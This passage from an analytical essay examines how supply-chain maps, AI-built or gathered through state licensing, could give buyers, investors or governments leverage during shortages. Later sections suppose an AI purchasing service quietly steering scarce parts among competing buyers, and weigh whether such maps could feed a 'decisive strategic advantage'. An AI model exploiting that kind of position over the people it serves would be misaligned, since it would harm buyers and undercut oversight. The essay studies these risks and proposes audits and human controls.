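An early buyer gains 2 units whether it is the only one or one of eight, but each late buyer loses more as knowledge spreads. With eight early buyers, a ninth would get 8.9 units by joining them and nothing by staying out. Each new map therefore gives the remaining buyers more reason to get one. If a unit earns its buyer $1 million and a map costs $500,000, the first buyer to get a map makes $1.5 million. When all ten have maps, they have spent $5 million and still have 80 units between them.

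Learning of a shortage early increases output only if there is still time to make more. If one buyer had placed a firm order two years earlier and the plant had built a line for another 20 units, all ten buyers could have had 10 units each. Toyota built its stock when chipmakers had spare capacity, so it took little from other buyers at the time. New glass cloth capacity takes almost two years to build, so a warning two years ahead could help prevent a shortage, but one that came only two months ahead would mostly shift cloth from one buyer to another.

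Some buyers cannot stock up even when they know they should. China is the main source of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and requires licences to export many of them. According to ThePrint's *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*, a Bloomberg report, Beijing signalled that it would suspect buyers of smuggling if they ordered more than they needed for production. Large German manufacturers were getting their licences quickly enough to keep producing, but had almost given up on emergency stockpiles.

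### How long would the lead last?

A large order can reveal what the buyer knows. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) studied this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, using a model in which some traders pay to learn about an asset's true value while others only watch its price. When the informed traders buy, the price rises, and the others can infer part of the informed traders' information. The price can't reveal everything, because then nobody would pay for information. As more traders become informed, the price reveals more, and the advantage of being informed shrinks until it just covers the cost.

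By this reasoning, cheap AI maps would be worth little. If any buyer could trace a hub for $5,000, buyers would keep doing so until the extra profit from having the map fell to about $5,000. A map's owner could keep a larger gain only if its rivals had to pay much more for the same information.

The model describes a market with a public price, so it fits glass cloth only loosely. Nittobo and its customers agree on prices privately, and the price rises during the shortage were tiny compared with the profit on a finished processor, so buyers who had secured cloth kept most of the gain. But a sole supplier sees every order, so it is likely to notice an unusual one. It can then raise its price, ration deliveries according to past purchases, or warn its other customers. The model probably fits shares in the supplier better, because their price is public.

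Rivals can also catch up by using similar AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took models that anyone can download and looked up when a publicly available closed model, one that its developer keeps on its own servers, had first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better downloadable model appears. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

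Both figures measure general ability, so the lag in tracing suppliers could be longer or shorter. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But most rivals can pay to use the same closed model, so they don't need a downloadable one. To stay more than a few months ahead, an owner would probably need exclusive access to a model or to data.

The best reason to think a slightly better AI could matter is that a short lead in knowledge can become a longer lead in supply. Three months is enough time to sign a contract, though not to build a glass furnace and often not to qualify a new chip. A competitor that recognised the glass cloth shortage three months after the companies that booked most of Nittobo's 2026 supply might have had to wait until 2027.

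### Seeing a hub and controlling it

Using a hub to put pressure on others requires authority over it as well as knowledge of where it is. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use economic networks to coerce each other. Companies build these networks to save money, and the networks tend to become centralised because newcomers connect to the members that already have the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

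A state can obtain information from a hub or use it to cut others off only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it act. SWIFT, a messaging service near Brussels, carries payment instructions for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies have made it hand over information and cut off banks. By Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could also obtain information from internet companies, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. This was so even though it had sole jurisdiction over those companies, while it needed its allies' cooperation to pressure SWIFT.

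Every bank knows about SWIFT, so the power it gives does not depend on secrecy. Banks stay because all the others use it and switching together is difficult. Leverage from a hidden hub would be harder to sustain, because the first threat would reveal the hub to its customers, who could start qualifying a substitute. They would be vulnerable until they finished, which could take many months for a diode and much longer for an advanced lithography machine. However, the makers of those machines are already well known, so they are not hidden hubs.

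Farrell and Newman argue against an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that economic dependence is usually mutual and becomes more balanced over time. The divided control of Nexperia, where each side could stop the other's half of production, partly supports both views. Farrell and Newman's detailed evidence concerns banking and the internet. They describe the evidence for supply chains as anecdotal and do not expect the same effects in commodities with many suppliers.

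### A map obtained through authority

Whoever has authority over a hub can use it to build a supply map, as China's rare-earth export licences show. On 4 April 2025, China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earths and related compounds, metals and magnets. The EU gets 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The Chinese exporter applies for the licence but relies on its European customers for details of who will use the material and for what, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm.

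By June 2025 Western companies were complaining that China's commerce ministry wanted production information and confidential client lists, according to The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*, which relays a Financial Times report. The export application forms asked for manufacturing diagrams, customer details and photographs showing where the mineral sits in the product, people who had seen them told Bloomberg. Some applications also asked for three years of past production figures and three years of forecasts. ThePrint points out that this information could show which companies have only one Chinese supplier or little stock.

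Chinese officials therefore do collect customers' supply data through the licences, but it is less certain that they have combined the forms into a usable map. Joris Teer, a security analyst quoted in Brussels Signal's *China clamps down on exports of non-restricted materials, analysts warn* (2025), says that China uses licences to "keep tabs" on Europe's defence-related supply chains, though this is an outsider's judgement about what the paperwork makes possible. Export-control agencies in other countries also ask who will use a product, but forecasts and manufacturing diagrams seem to be more than an agency would need to find that out.

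The German government had much less success getting the same information. ThePrint reports that the economy ministry sent companies questionnaires about what China was collecting and got no answers. The German embassy in Beijing gave China a list of priority applications, which helped larger firms get their licences but also gave Chinese officials a clearer view of Germany's weak points. The EU has tried to build its own record. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) describes a platform where companies can register their licence requests and any problems. German companies answered Beijing because they needed the magnets, and neither Berlin nor Brussels had anything comparable to withhold. Even a very good AI would not find the forms through a web search.

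China has kept its licensing system but suspended some of its wider controls. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A month earlier, Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) quoted the commerce ministry as hoping Europe would respond by helping with licences for Chinese companies. The licences evidently help China negotiate as well as gather information.

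Using this leverage also weakens it over time. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that even countries without a dispute with Beijing have started diversifying their supply, because they cannot tell which dispute will next affect their companies. China's leverage may last for years because rare earths are hard to replace, but a maker of one obscure coating could expect its customers to leave much sooner.

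### Could a map lead to authority?

One reply to Farrell and Newman is that someone with a good map could buy the authority. A supplier can be tiny compared with the output that depends on it, as in the Hungarian network. An investor could use the map to find a small company to buy, or a supplier to sign to an exclusive contract, before anyone else saw its importance.

An investor could make a large profit from such a supplier while costing the industry only a small share of its own. Suppose a company sells a ten-cent part for each of 10 million cars a year, for $1 million in sales. A new owner raises the price to $5. Carmakers that earn $2,000 on each car would rather pay than stop production, so the owner collects an extra $49 million a year, or about $74 million if the carmakers need 18 months to qualify another maker. During that time, the carmakers lose about a quarter of one percent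 of their $20 billion yearly profit.

Refusing to supply the carmakers would do far more damage, but the owner would lose its income and probably face lawsuits. Governments and courts can also step in quickly once they recognise the problem, as they did in the Netherlands over Nexperia.

Many governments also screen investments before or after a sale. In November 2022, for example, the British government ordered Nexperia to sell 86% of a chip plant in Newport, Wales, that it had taken over the previous year. Screening is less effective when the company being bought is a hidden hub, because officials may overlook the importance of a small resin or coating maker for the same reasons its customers do. Screening laws also tend to focus on foreign buyers and sensitive industries, and officials may never see an ordinary supply contract. A better map could therefore help governments decide which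 sales to examine, as well as help investors decide what to buy.

An AI cannot currently own a company in its own name, but it can have some authority over supply if a company lets it place orders. Within one purchasing department, this authority is limited because managers can cap its spending, approve large contracts themselves and take away its access.

The risk grows if many competing buyers use the same AI service. Its operator could see all their orders, much as a state with authority over SWIFT can see payments. If one service ordered for all ten buyers in the example, it could influence which of them got 10 units and which got 6. The service would also be a hub itself, and a buyer might not know how many rivals used it. Sensible precautions would be to keep each customer's data separate, let outside auditors inspect the order records, and make sure staff can still place orders without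 the service. Governments could also ask how many buyers of a critical part rely on one provider, as they already do in other industries where a few companies serve everyone.

This is the strongest reply to the objection that seeing a supply chain doesn't give an AI the authority to act on it, but it is more about who controls purchasing than who has the best map. An ordinary AI with access to the orders of ten companies could have more influence over a shortage than a far more capable one that can only read the web.

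### Is this a decisive strategic advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The gains in the earlier examples are much smaller positional advantages, which come from being better placed in a network than others and shrink when others are equally well placed. Toyota sold more cars than its rivals during the chip shortage, but it gained no power over them and eventually had to stop its own production lines.

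Even disruptions as large as the 2011 earthquake and the chip shortage that began in 2020 did not come close to giving anyone such a lead. Both were accidents, and a deliberate strategy might achieve more, but they show that people repair plants, share stocks and change designs once they know what is wrong.

Britain before the First World War had both a supply map and the authority to act on it. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James, who says that Britain's position as the hub of trade, finance and insurance gave its planners a unique view of where strategic goods went. They also cite Nicholas Lambert's history of Britain's plans to use its control of communications to disrupt enemy economies. Lambert argues that Britain began to carry out such a plan in 1914 but soon drew back, because it was hurting British trade and angering the United States. Other historians dispute how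 central the plan was, but it did not bring a quick end to the war, which lasted four years.

A supply map could matter more if it contributed to a larger advantage, most plausibly by helping an AI developer get more processors. AI companies compete for processors, and in the ten-buyer example the early buyer gets 25% more units than it would with equal shares. A developer with 25% more processors could train larger models or run more copies of them, and might use those to find the next shortage sooner. This still depends on the extra processors producing a lasting lead, which is a separate question, and on the developer getting everything else it needs, since extra substrates are no use without memory or electricity.

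An AI or its owner would also have a reason not to use the map to damage the chip industry, because the AI's own processors depend on ASML, TSMC and Nittobo. But existing processors would keep working, which weakens this deterrent. If 5% of them failed each year, about 86% would still be running after three years. An owner that cared only about staying ahead of its rivals might also accept a shortage that hurt them more than it hurt the owner.

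The dependence matters more because it gives others power over AI developers. Governments with jurisdiction over the chip plants, the machine makers or the data centres can restrict what a developer receives. Nobody can replace these hubs within a few years, and a perfect map of them would not give a developer authority over them.

### Public maps and private maps

If all ten buyers know about the shortage, none has an advantage, so publishing a supply map would remove much of its competitive value. It would also spread the cost of mapping, which buyers may not want to pay alone. Köse and colleagues argue for open maps partly because commercial databases are expensive and cover mainly large, listed companies. Small manufacturers that can afford neither a database nor a team of analysts would probably gain the most.

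An open map would also inform people who want to cause harm, especially those who know little already. A government that licenses exports may have better information than any public map, but a small group without that access would learn more. Defenders also need time to use the information. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, but a factory owner can't build a second plant that quickly.

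Publishing during a shortage could also set off a rush to stockpile. If the ten buyers each tried to add two months' stock within a year, their orders would rise from 100 units to about 117. The plant would still make 80, and some of those would go to warehouses instead of into products. Publishing while the plant had spare capacity would be better.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish how concentrated the supply of each material is, but keep plant addresses, stocks and recovery times with a body that can warn the affected buyers. Diem and colleagues similarly reported the number of critical Hungarian firms and their industries without naming the firms. The body would need strict limits on its use of the data, like those Toyota agreed with its suppliers, because a complete private map would be valuable to anyone who stole or misused it. The body would also need a way to get answers,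 which the German ministry did not have.

Some governments may restrict outsiders from mapping their industries. In April 2026, China published regulations on supply-chain security that took effect immediately, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026). The regulations require government departments to monitor critical industries and promote information sharing within them. Article 13 allows the authorities to act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while collecting information about supply chains in China.

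Lawyers differ on how far this goes. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* summarises the article as a ban on unauthorised investigations, but the translation in the same document covers only collection that violates Chinese laws or rules. In *China issues new supply chain security regulations*, White & Case does not expect a blanket restriction on legitimate due diligence. But it warns that companies may attract scrutiny if they hire outsiders to study dependencies and bottlenecks, or gather China-related supply data at a head office abroad.

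If companies and researchers respond by avoiding such work, public maps will have their largest gaps in China, which makes a large share of the world's goods. Chinese officials could fill in those gaps from their own records, while buyers elsewhere would have only the public maps.
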